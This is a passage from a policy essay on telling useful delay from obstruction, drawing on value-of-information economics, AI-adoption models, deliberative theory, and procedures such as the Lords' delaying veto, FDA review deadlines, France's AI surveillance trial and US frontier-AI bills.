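New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. The federal government has repeatedly tried to block such laws. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before Newsom signed SB 53. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 was still in force in November 2026. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could remove the duties it imposes without replacing them.

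## How to tell useful delay from obstruction

Gavin Newsom's veto delayed California's AI law for a year, and the study he commissioned shaped the next bill. The SPD's leaders also asked for more thought before a decision, which delayed Germany's missiles for 16 months, but their working group proposed conditions the party had already written down before the delay. Whether such a request is reasonable depends first on how much there is left to learn and what would be lost by waiting.

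### What another review is worth

*Readiness Heuristics*, an essay on decision-making, recommends putting off a decision when the chance that you will change your mind, multiplied by the improvement you expect from changing it, is greater than what you lose by waiting.

Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy target-recognition software that has a one-in-six chance of a serious fault, which would cost €50 million to fix after delivery. A review costs €3 million, including the cost of doing without the software in the meantime, and has a 60 percent chance of finding the fault if it exists. The first review therefore has a 10 percent chance of averting a €50 million loss. It is worth €5 million on average and costs €3 million, so the ministry should wait for it.

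If the review finds nothing, the chance that the software has the fault drops to about 7 percent. A second review of the same kind has a 4 percent chance of finding it and is worth 2.2, less than it costs. A third has about a 2 percent chance and is worth 1, against a cost of 3. Later reviews are worth less even though the reviewers are just as careful, because the earlier reviews would probably have found the fault if it were there.

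If a review examines a question nobody has checked, such as how the software behaves when an enemy jams the radio link, the chance of finding a fault may be 10 percent again. Someone who asks for a third round should therefore be able to say what it will examine that the first two did not. Polle found that the Bundestag's drone debate produced few new arguments, which suggests that members spent much of it reviewing the same questions again.

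People can accept this rule and still disagree because they put different figures into it. They disagree most about how much harm waiting does. A defence minister counts the soldiers who go without protection during the delay. A member who thinks the weapon should never exist puts the harm at zero, so even a 2 percent chance of learning something justifies another review, and that member can sincerely call for more debate indefinitely.

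Delaying the decision on Britain's submarines cost roughly £1.6 billion. Danny Alexander, drawing on the official study, put the saving from buying three submarines and ending continuous patrols at about £4 billion. On money alone, the delay was worthwhile only if the study had at least a 40 percent chance of leading to that choice, and few people in 2010 would have put the chance that high. The government had other reasons to postpone, mainly its budget, but the study took 26 months and did not require a wait until 2016.

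### Steps that cannot be undone

The case for waiting is stronger when one choice is irreversible. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works this out for the development of wild land. Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years. The dam is worth 6 in each of two decades. The untouched valley is worth 4 in the first decade. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth nothing or 14, and by then the government will know which.

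Building the dam now yields 12. Keeping the valley for good yields 4 in the first decade and an average of 7 after that, or 11 in total, so a planner who overlooks the chance to learn will build. But a planner who waits can choose after learning the answer. Waiting yields 4 in the first decade and then either 6 from a dam or 14 from the valley, which averages 10, for an average total of 14.

Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the gain from being able to learn before committing. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. Here it is 3, the difference between the value of waiting with the prospect of an answer and the value of waiting without one. The planner in this example cares only about averages, not about avoiding risk.

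The result depends on the dam being permanent. If the government could remove it at no cost, it should build at once, collect 6, and then choose in the second decade, for a total of 16. So people who ask for more time should be able to name the step that cannot be undone. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. The Bundeswehr can put its missiles back in storage, though it cannot undo a strike.

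Inaction can be irreversible too, so an argument from irreversibility has to compare the effects of acting with the effects of waiting. If Britain had done nothing until its old submarines wore out, it could not have replaced them for more than a decade. If dozens of armies build units around autonomous weapons while diplomats talk, later negotiators will face armies already organized around those weapons.

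### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists who have applied this reasoning to AI disagree about whether people learn anything by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and it does more damage the more capable it is. As time passes without a disaster, people think one is less likely.

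Their formula for when a sector should switch to a new technology compares this year's gain with the expected loss from being unable to switch back. Suppose the new technology produces 20 percent more than the old and has a 20 percent chance of being harmful. If it is harmful, a disaster has about a 10 percent chance of striking each year. The disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output every year, with a 50 percent chance that the sector could not switch back. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the new technology and 1 percent with the old, and the discount rate is 5 percent. At the start, the annual gain from switching is 0.2 times the old output and the expected loss is 0.65 times, so the sector should wait. After about nine years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is harmful has dropped to about 9 percent and the expected loss falls below the gain. If a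 sector could always switch back, it should adopt the technology immediately.

The best path for the whole economy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. A faster-improving technology can even justify a longer wait, because the possible damage grows with it. In the example, raising its growth from 2 to 4 percent lengthens the wait to nearly 12 years. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves may adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage.

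One model assumes that people learn about a technology's harms simply because time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that people learn from use. In his model, the more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to discover a harm before the second.

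Suppose an AI tool brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3. Someone who expected to learn nothing would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below a third. Now suppose the chance is 40 percent and the planner can withdraw the tool. Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but shows whether the tool is harmful. There is a 60 percent chance that it is harmless and brings another 1, which is worth 0.9 today if the planner discounts the future a little. The total is positive, so the planner should adopt. The break-even chance of harm is about 49 percent. (Gans's draft prints a formula that gives a higher figure, apparently because of a sign error, but his own equations lead to this one.)

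With a 30 percent chance of harm, full adoption is best if the planner can withdraw the tool, but if not, the planner should start at only about 59 percent of full adoption. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution. They disagree about where information about harms comes from, which varies from harm to harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

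Some harms from weapons can be found in testing, while others appear only in use. A test range can show whether a warhead detonates, but only use at the front in Ukraine showed how often HX-2 drones lost contact with their operators. It is also hard to learn from a hearing how carefully a tired operator checks a target that software proposes. The Bundestag could debate armed drones for a decade and learn little about such problems, because the Bundeswehr had no armed drones. A small first purchase provides more information. Gans recommends this approach for AI in general in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), which calls for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. But either has to be small enough to stop, and for some harms even a small experiment kills people.

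Both models describe a single planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. They include no veto players, and no one in them benefits from the delay itself.

### Consent

The planner in these models also does not need anybody's agreement, but a parliament does, because it spends the money and risks the lives of people who voted against the decision. A debate that changes no votes may still be worthwhile if the losing side comes to accept the result as fair.

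Some philosophers hold that deliberation makes laws legitimate. Bächtiger and Tschentscher (2007), in *Deliberative Demokratie zwischen Faktizität und Geltung*, trace this idea to Jürgen Habermas, who held that a law is legitimate if it comes from procedures that give people grounds to presume a rational result. Joshua Cohen required that citizens treat deliberation itself as the source of a law's legitimacy and treat one another as equal participants in it. Manin, in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle*, argues that debating both for and against a proposal improves the decision and treats the minority with respect. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton warn that deliberation works only if participants really enter as equals. Rolf Mützenich's complaint about who was heard in the drone debate was a respectable argument of this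 kind.

The same theory describes an ideal debate in which participants have unlimited time, anyone may join and nobody is under pressure. No parliament can meet these conditions, so anyone can truthfully call any real debate incomplete. Bächtiger and Tschentscher note that voting is not itself deliberation, because it cuts off the time for further argument. A democracy therefore has to stop debates that are unfinished by this standard.

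Ian Shapiro, a political scientist at Yale, doubts that parliaments should aim for such debate at all. *Collusion in Restraint of Democracy* (Shapiro, 2017) separates deliberation, in which people look for agreement, from argument, in which each side tries to win. Rules that require agreement are meant to make people listen, but Shapiro writes that "it is not possible to design institutions to induce good faith," and such rules also give power to whoever minds deadlock least. Juries have to be unanimous so that their members will talk through their doubts, but a stubborn juror with nothing better to do can hold out until the other eleven give in. Shapiro puts small coalition parties and American senators who filibuster in the same position.

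He would rather have two strong parties that compete over programmes, with the winner free to act and accountable for the results. Coalitions blur that responsibility, as the German case shows. In 2021 a voter angry that the drones were unarmed could blame the SPD for refusing to arm them or the Christian Democrats for starting the assessment two years late, and would have been partly right either way. But his remedy depends on an electoral system that produces two big parties, which Germany does not have, and it does not apply in Geneva. Bächtiger and Beste also think he is too pessimistic, and argue from empirical research that politicians can deliberate in the right institutions.

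Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, thinks Western democratic thought has long focused more on resisting government than on making it work, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Jane J. Mansbridge*. She thinks people form governments mainly to do things together that none of them would do alone, and that this requires coercion they accept as legitimate.

Her example is a machine that doubles whatever people put into a common pot and shares it out equally. If 300 people each put in $100, each gets back $200. But anyone who puts in nothing keeps the $100 and still receives about $199, so everyone is tempted to hold back, and if they all do, the machine is useless. A $200 fine for holding back solves the problem, provided that people agree to it. Limits on autonomous weapons pose a similar problem, since each state gains if all accept them and may gain more if only its rivals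 do. Russia and the United States are being asked to agree to such limits, just as the people in the example must agree to the fine.

Mansbridge (2012), in *On the Importance of Getting Things Done*, argues that failing to decide does harm because "Trend plus inaction equals drift." Global warming is one of her examples, and unregulated weapons that improve every year would also fit. She still wants the minority to keep its power to object. In a later essay, she asks for more negotiation, much of it in private, provided the relevant interests are fairly represented and the negotiators publish their reasons afterwards, whereas in Geneva the reasons came out mostly through leaks.

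### Whether a veto improves the debate

A party that holds a veto often says that its resistance forces everyone to argue better. Some political scientists agree, reasoning that when everyone must consent, nobody can outvote an opponent, so persuasion is the best option left. But David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen use game theory to argue that a unanimity rule encourages supporters of the status quo to share what they know but gives everyone else reason to withhold information, so honest discussion breaks down.

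The best-known test is the work of Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Marco Steenbergen. *Antecedents of deliberation* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) compares 52 parliamentary debates, some public and some behind closed doors, in Switzerland, the United States, Germany and Britain, which were chosen because their institutions differ. The researchers used an index to score each speech that made a demand. The score depended on how fully the speaker justified the demand, whether they appealed to the common good, how respectfully they treated other people's demands and counterarguments, and whether they offered a compromise. Two people who scored the same speeches independently mostly agreed.

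Bächtiger and Tschentscher found that veto power made little difference to the quality of debate. It had a weak positive effect on respect or none, depending on the statistical model. It did not affect how often speakers conceded that an opponent had a point, or make them justify themselves more fully or offer more compromises. Other conditions mattered more, though their effects were also small. Speakers were more respectful in second chambers, behind closed doors, on subjects that did not divide the parties deeply, and in Switzerland, where all the main parties govern together. But behind closed doors they also gave fewer reasons and appealed less to the common good. Debates came close to the ideal only when several favourable conditions came together, as in a closed committee of the Swiss upper house on an uncontroversial subject.

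Weapons divide parties more deeply than most subjects, so the drone debates probably took place under poor conditions, regardless of who held a veto. In a study of 20 debates in the committee that settles disputes between Germany's two chambers, Spörndli found that better discussion went with more unanimous decisions. The quality of discussion hardly affected whether the decisions favoured the worst off, which depended on who had the votes in the committee.

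This research has weaknesses. *Deliberation in parliaments*, a critical review, objects that only the measures of respect moved as the hypotheses predicted, and that speakers often praised an opponent's argument without changing their own position. The index cannot detect a speaker who hides a tactic behind polite words. It also covers only formal speeches, not the talks beforehand, where members may do most of their persuading. The review lists an opposition veto among the conditions that the original book found favourable, but Steiner, Steenbergen and colleagues (2005) leave it out of their summary in *The Deliberative Dimensions of Legislatures*. The discrepancy would make sense if the effect appeared in some models and not in others. Bächtiger and Hangartner (2010) later found, in Swiss and German debates, that party strategy as well as institutions shapes the quality of debate.

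Veto players may also do less harm than Tsebelis's theory predicts. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010) compared countries and found no sign that those with more veto players were worse at adjusting their policies when circumstances changed. It suggests that parties that expect to deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate, because one that blocks a sensible change today may need a favour tomorrow. Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats were deadlocked over missiles in 2020 but approved attack drones together in 2026.

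The existence of a veto does not determine whether a delay is useful or obstructive. Anyone who uses a veto to ask for more debate has to show that the debate will accomplish something in that case.

### Questions to ask about a request for delay

Five questions follow fairly directly from the value of waiting and from the cases.

- Has the person who wants time named the open question?
- Could any answer to it change that person's vote?
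- Is there an end date?
- When others meet the demands, do new ones replace them?
- Who gains from the default outcome?

The most revealing of these is whether an answer could change the vote, because information that changes nothing has no value in the calculation. It is also the hardest to check from outside. The simplest method is to ask those who want more debate, beforehand and on the record, what finding would lead them to vote yes. Supporters of the proposal should also have to say what would change their minds. When Liam Fox announced the study of alternatives to Trident, he already expected it to confirm his view, so the Conservatives were no more open to its findings than the most committed opponents of the submarines.

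A new demand that responds to a recent event should be judged differently from one that its author could have made two years earlier. In March 2021, the SPD's executive had a point when it cited the recent war between Azerbaijan and Armenia. By that standard, Mützenich's wish to hear doctors and clergy came late, after the ministry's debate and the hearing that the SPD itself had requested.

The table applies the questions to the request that did most to postpone the decision in each case. For the German attack drones, that is the budget committee's demand for another vote on spending above €1 billion.

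| Request | Open question | Answer that could change the vote | End date | New demands | Who gains from the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD leaders, December 2020 | Ethics of armed drones, in general terms | Unclear; several party branches rejected the weapons on principle | None, except "not this term" | Yes, after a report and a hearing | Opponents of the weapons |
| Budget committee, February 2026 | Whether the drones work and are worth the price | Yes; without a majority, orders stop at the ceiling | None; the amount spent triggers the vote | None so far | Opponents of further orders |
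| Liberal Democrats, 2010 | Three questions about alternatives to Trident | Yes; the leaders gave up looking for another weapon | Around 2016, and the government kept to it | Partly; fewer submarines instead of another weapon | Opponents of replacement, had design work stopped |
| United States and Russia, November 2026 | Whether existing law is enough | No sign of one | A report in 2028, but no date for rules | Yes, after experts agreed on a definition | States that want a free hand |
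| Newsom, September 2024 | How AI's abilities are developing | Yes; he signed a weaker bill | None, but the study took nine months | No; he dropped an objection | AI developers |

The answers cannot be added up into a score. Somebody gained from the default in all five cases, so such a gain does not prove obstruction by itself. It does help an observer decide how closely to examine the other answers. There is some reason to believe a party that asks for a delay that would hurt its own interests.

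The lack of an end date also matters less than one might expect. Newsom's study finished in nine months without one, while the date in Geneva only requires the experts to write a report. A deadline helps when something happens if nobody acts by then, but even that can fail. Shapiro recalls that in August 2011 Congress arranged $1.1 trillion in automatic spending cuts, so unwelcome that both parties were expected to compromise before January 2013. They did not, the cuts took effect, and each party blamed the other. He wonders whether both had wanted the cuts without having to vote for them.

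### The European Union's postponement of 2026

EU legislators' recent vote to delay parts of the AI Act is a new test case for telling useful delay from obstruction. The Act, adopted in 2024, treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including sorting job applicants and scoring people for credit. Companies that supply such systems must assess and reduce the risks, keep logs and make it possible for people to supervise the systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

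The specific open question was what the technical standards would require. These standards translate general duties into things an engineer can check, and the standards bodies were late in finishing them. The European Commission argued in November 2025 that companies could not reasonably comply until the standards were finished. A company that guesses a requirement wrong pays for compliance twice, so there was something to gain from waiting, and it was fairly clear when the standards would be ready.

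The default in Brussels was also unusual, because the duties would have begun automatically on 2 August even if the debate had continued. Those who wanted to postpone them had to win majorities in the European Parliament and among the member states, and finished six days before the deadline. In Berlin and Geneva, people who wanted to wait only had to prevent a decision. Elected politicians voted for the postponement in Brussels, and voters can hold them accountable for it.

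The delay looks worse because the amendment also postponed the logs and the duty to report serious incidents. Companies may go on using the systems for another 16 months, and by Gans's reasoning that use should bring their harms to light, but regulators will see less of what the systems do to people during that time. A lawmaker who wanted time for the standards could have postponed the costly design requirements and let the reporting start on schedule.

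The Commission had at first proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that the necessary support, including the standards, was ready, and no later than the new dates. The legislators kept only the dates. This gave companies certainty, but the protection will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

The clearest evidence will come in 2027. If the standards are ready and the duties begin that December, the postponement will have served the purpose its supporters gave for it. If the standards are ready but companies name another obstacle, the standards were probably never their real objection. A second postponement because the standards are unfinished would be harder to interpret. It might mean that the task is difficult, or that the people writing the standards, many of whom work for the companies concerned, are in no hurry.

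### Mixed motives

These questions don't reveal why someone wants a delay, and there is often more than one reason, as with the Liberal Democrats and the SPD. A member may have sincere doubts and also find the delay convenient.

There is a good argument for leaving motives aside. The index of debate quality does not score sincerity, partly because nobody can know what a speaker privately thinks. Bächtiger and Tschentscher also defend the omission on principle, arguing that a democratic procedure binds people to what they say in it, whatever their private reservations. They cite the political theorist Elizabeth Markovits, who warned that too much attention to sincerity can be used to discipline and exclude people, and overlooks that most speakers want several things at once. The five questions likewise apply to the request, not the person making it. If a party says it needs to know whether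 crews will be stationed in the area of operations, others may answer and expect it to vote accordingly, even if they suspect it never cared about the answer.

Judging a request by whether it names a question and a date can also be unfair. A party with experienced staff can learn to name both while still intending to say no. A member with no staff, or citizens who will live near a base, may have a serious worry that they cannot yet phrase as a question, and the test would count that against them. The remedy is to help them phrase it before the time limit starts to run. A ministry that has worked on a weapon for three years usually knows the open questions and can publish them.

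## Procedures that reach a decision on time

A rule that fixes what happens when time runs out works even if the people asking for more time don't say what they want it for. Cloture in the US Senate sets no such deadline, because it needs 60 senators who want the debate to end. The German budget committee's staged approval of attack drones doesn't either, because it brings a second vote only when spending reaches a ceiling. Britain, Germany, the United States and France have each used a rule that runs on the calendar, with mixed results.

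### Britain's delaying veto

A delaying veto lets its holder postpone a decision for a limited time but not block it permanently. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, has had one since 1911. Until then the Lords could reject any bill, and in 1909 they rejected the government's budget. They gave up that power after two general elections, once the king had agreed to appoint enough new peers to outvote them.

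Under the Parliament Act 1911, a bill could become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three successive sessions over at least two years. A second act in 1949 shortened this to two sessions and one year. The year starts with the first Commons debate on the principle of the bill, before the Lords have seen it, and ends when the Commons passes the bill again. The two sessions may fall on either side of a general election, so voters sometimes have a say in between. If a bill deals only with taxes or spending, the Lords can delay it for only one month.

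In the century after 1911, Parliament passed seven acts this way. The last was the Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting foxes with dogs in England and Wales. The Commons first passed the ban in July 2003. The Lords preferred a system of licences and had not finished with the bill when the session ended. The Commons passed it again in September 2004, and it became law that November, 16 months after the first vote. The SPD's postponement of December 2020 also lasted 16 months, but the Lords had to put forward an alternative, and everyone knew roughly when they would lose the power to block the bill.

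The Lords have more influence than the count of seven acts in a century suggests. A minister who wants a bill passed this year will often accept an amendment rather than wait until next year, as Fong and Krehbiel's model of a modest right to delay predicts.

The delay does little to improve a bill that the Commons forces through, because the text has to be essentially the same both times. The Commons can suggest changes, but they take effect only if the Lords agree. In 2004 the Commons offered to delay the hunting ban until July 2006, and the Lords wanted December 2007. They could not agree, so the ban began in February 2005, earlier than either had proposed.

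Opponents can also use a delay to act outside parliament. In 1912 the government introduced a bill to give Ireland its own parliament, and the Lords rejected it twice. During the two-year delay, unionists in Ulster formed a private army and smuggled in rifles. The bill became law in September 1914, after the First World War had begun, but Parliament suspended it at once and it never took effect.

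The limit on the Lords' veto does not cover bills that start in the Lords, or most of the regulations that ministers make under existing laws. A bill on the use of data, which started in the Lords, became a fight about AI in 2025. The peers voted several times to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on, and the Commons removed the requirement each time. The Lords could have blocked the bill for good, but they gave way in June 2025, after the government had agreed to publish reports on AI and copyright. They did so because by custom the unelected house yields in the end, and parties in a coalition have no similar custom to restrain them.

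If the SPD had held only a one-year delaying veto in December 2020, the veto would have run out in December 2021, only four months before the committees approved the missiles. But the party would have known that the missiles would go to a vote with or without its consent, so it would have had good reason to spend the year bargaining for the limits it wanted.

### Approval by silence

Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed deployments abroad, normally in advance. A law of March 2005 set out the approval procedure, with a shorter version for missions of "low intensity and scope". These missions involve few soldiers, are plainly of minor importance and are not part of a war. Typical examples are a scouting party that carries weapons only for self-defence and individual soldiers serving with an allied force or a UN mission.

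The government sends its request to the president of the Bundestag, who passes it to the leaders of the parliamentary groups and the relevant committees and has it distributed to every member. The Bundestag counts as having agreed unless a group or 5 percent of the members (32 of today's 630) ask for a debate within seven days. A request for a debate moves the matter to the ordinary procedure, in which the whole Bundestag votes and can accept or refuse the government's request but not change it.

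The law therefore makes it easy to ask for a debate, but nobody can prevent a decision by asking for one. When the seven days end, either the mission has approval or it goes to a vote of the members.

Governments have rarely used the short route, and mostly for missions with only a handful of soldiers. They have usually preferred a full vote even for small missions, probably because a large majority gives soldiers and ministers political cover. So there is little evidence of how well the short route would work for a mission that divided the parties.

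American arms sales also show how much depends on who can break the silence. The president must tell Congress about a large sale and may go ahead after 30 days, or 15 for close allies, unless Congress passes a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents in practice need two-thirds of both chambers, whereas in Berlin 32 members can force the government to win a majority. Congress has never overridden such a veto. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

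The EU's AI Act already allows approval by silence. A company that wants to test certain high-risk AI systems on the public outside a laboratory must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. This protects the company from an office that never replies, but it also means a plan can be approved without anyone reading it.

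The German budget committee would run the same risk. Its members have so many contracts to review that seven days of silence would be weak evidence that anyone had looked. The procedure would still suit cheap software updates that might not be covered by the committee's ceiling on attack drone orders. If the ministry had to announce every update that reduces the operator's role, and any parliamentary group could call for a vote, most updates would pass without taking up the committee's time. Seven days is probably too short, though, because a group would need to find an engineer who could explain what the update does.

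### Deadlines for drug reviews

The largest body of evidence on deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency commits to targets for how quickly it acts on applications. It first aimed to act on 90 percent of ordinary applications within 12 months, later shortened to 10 months, and on 90 percent of priority applications within six months.

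The FDA can meet its deadline by approving a drug, refusing it or asking for more data. If it misses the date, the drug stays off the market, so the deadline puts pressure on the reviewers without changing that default. Every five years Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay for reviews, and the FDA would have trouble at the next renewal if it kept missing its targets.

Reviews became much faster. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA's approvals had also bunched up just before the deadlines. They found that, compared with drugs approved at other times, drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

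These estimates are rough because companies withdraw few drugs. If companies eventually withdraw 2 percent of the drugs approved at other times, an odds ratio of 5.5 means they withdraw about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline. But the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8, so the true figure could be from under 3 percent to about 36 percent.

FDA officials disputed the result in a letter to the same journal. They said that the data contained errors and that their own analysis of the agency's records showed no significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data but stood by the conclusion. In 2012 he and three other co-authors published a larger study in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. They also looked at the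 FDA's outside advisory committees and suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review.

Difficult drugs probably explain part of the difference, but not all of it. If reviewers settle easy cases early, difficult drugs pile up near the deadline, and these would have caused trouble whenever the FDA approved them. But the most difficult drugs should also be among those that miss the deadline, and Carpenter's comparison group includes these.

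Even if Carpenter is right, the deadlines may have done more good than harm, because patients got useful drugs sooner. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000. These figures cover the whole system of fees and deadlines, including the extra reviewers, who may account for much of the gain. Much of the harm may have come from the last-minute rush.

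The FDA may take three more months to decide on a drug if the company submits a major new set of data shortly before the deadline. Anyone can check whether that condition is met. A reviewer who simply feels unready gets no extension and has to approve or refuse the drug.

### France's trial of AI surveillance

An expiry clause ends a permission on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The French Parliament included one in its May 2023 law on the Paris Olympics, which allowed the authorities to try out software that analyzes live video from fixed cameras and drones.

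The law allowed the software only at sporting, festive or cultural events that faced a particular risk of terrorism or serious danger to people. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use for at most a month at a time and could renew the authorisation. A decree listed eight things the software could look for, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires, people on the ground, dangerous crowding, and people or vehicles going the wrong way or entering a closed area. The law banned facial recognition and any other identification by bodily features. The software could only alert a person, who decided what to do.

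The permission ran until 31 March 2025, nearly seven months after the Paralympics closed. Parliament also required an evaluation by the end of 2024. A committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court, carried out the evaluation, and its report became public in January 2025.

The software did fairly well at spotting people in closed areas or walking the wrong way, especially in the enclosed spaces of the Paris metro. It was unreliable at estimating how crowded a place was and did badly at detecting abandoned objects. In stations of the national railway, the SNCF, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 62 percent were false and only 21 were useful to the staff.

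One test of the expiry clause is whether members of parliament then based their decision on this evidence. Some officials had taken a position before the evaluation appeared. Laurent Nuñez, the Paris police chief, told members in September 2024, more than three months before its release, that he wanted the trial to continue. In March 2025 Parliament extended the trial to the end of 2027 by adding an article to a bill on safety in public transport. The Constitutional Council struck out the article in April because it was not closely enough connected to the bill first submitted to the Senate. By then, the permission for the trial had already lapsed. In early 2026 Parliament revived the trial, again until the end of 2027, in the law on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps.

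The expiry date forced Parliament to make a second decision, and then a third. It also stopped use of the software for about a year, which opponents could not have achieved if the 2023 law had been permanent. But Parliament attached both extensions to larger bills that members had other reasons to support. Neither vote settled whether the police should have such software permanently.

A trial that clearly succeeds or fails raises the question of whether to adopt the software permanently or stop using it, but patchy results look like a reason to extend the trial. The poor results therefore made it easier for supporters to keep the software by asking for more evidence, just as opponents of arming Germany's drones had kept them unarmed by asking for more debate.

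A law can make this harder by stating in advance what result would end the permission. If Parliament had required in 2023 that the software drop any task in which more than half the alerts were false, abandoned-object detection would have come off the list in 2025 without another debate. The authorities might then have chosen easy places for the trial to keep the false-alert rate down, so the evaluator would also have to choose the places.

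Other countries' experience suggests that expiry clauses have modest effects. The Bundestag normally limits mandates for missions abroad to about a year, but it has never refused a government's request to send or keep troops, and it renewed the mission in Afghanistan for almost two decades. Britain passed a "temporary" law against terrorism in 1974, days after the Birmingham pub bombings, and kept it in force through renewals and new versions until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. Ministers still had to explain to parliament each time why they needed the power, and members sometimes got changes in return. Refusals are rare, partly because by the renewal date an organisation depends on the permission and nobody wants to be blamed for the next attack.

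### The proposals before the US Congress

In the summer and autumn of 2026, members of Congress and AI companies drafted several frontier-model laws that use these procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares the legislature to Treebeard, a very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Treebeard needs a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

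The bill furthest along is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses, as the armed ships bill did in 1917.

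| Proposal | Who must act | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | An agency, if it wants a longer wait | Before the first 60 to 90 days end | The company may use the new model to build the next one |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department, which must persuade a federal court | No fixed date; a court's order lasts 45 days | The model stays in use |
| FRONTIER Act | The secretary of commerce | No fixed date for the first order, which lapses after 45 days; a final order lapses after 90 | The model stays in use, or comes back into use when an order lapses |
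| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 | The developer and the government's testers | Before release | The model stays unreleased |

Only the bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would hold a model back by default. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that developers above a computing threshold would have to go through before putting a model on the market. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the programme would end after at most seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for a permanent system within 360 days.

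#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53 for both training compute and what counts as a catastrophic risk. The bill would place the most duties on companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the company keeps catastrophic risks acceptably low.

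An evaluator that finds such a risk to be imminent must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A first, provisional order needs only a preliminary judgement and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time. If the company applies to have the order lifted, the secretary must answer within 14 days.

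The order expires unless it is renewed, so each renewal requires a fresh decision and the default favours release. That default suits an emergency power, which a government could abuse against a company it dislikes. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order at the company's hearing. A federal court can review the result.

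The timetable's one weak point is that a long hearing could end the restriction. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force and, if the company has asked for a hearing, only after ruling on it. If the hearing ran past the forty-fifth day, the provisional order would lapse, and the secretary could not issue another for the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed. The bill calls the hearing "expedited", and the secretary decides when to rule, but a company under an order would have a strong incentive to contest each point at length. Congress could remove that incentive by keeping the provisional order in force until the ruling.

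The evaluator has three days to report a danger, but the secretary has no deadline for the first decision and can leave the report unanswered while the model stays in use. One official was able to keep the German missiles from a vote in the same way, by not passing on a document. Requiring the secretary to answer each referral in writing within, say, ten days would at least make a refusal visible to somebody.

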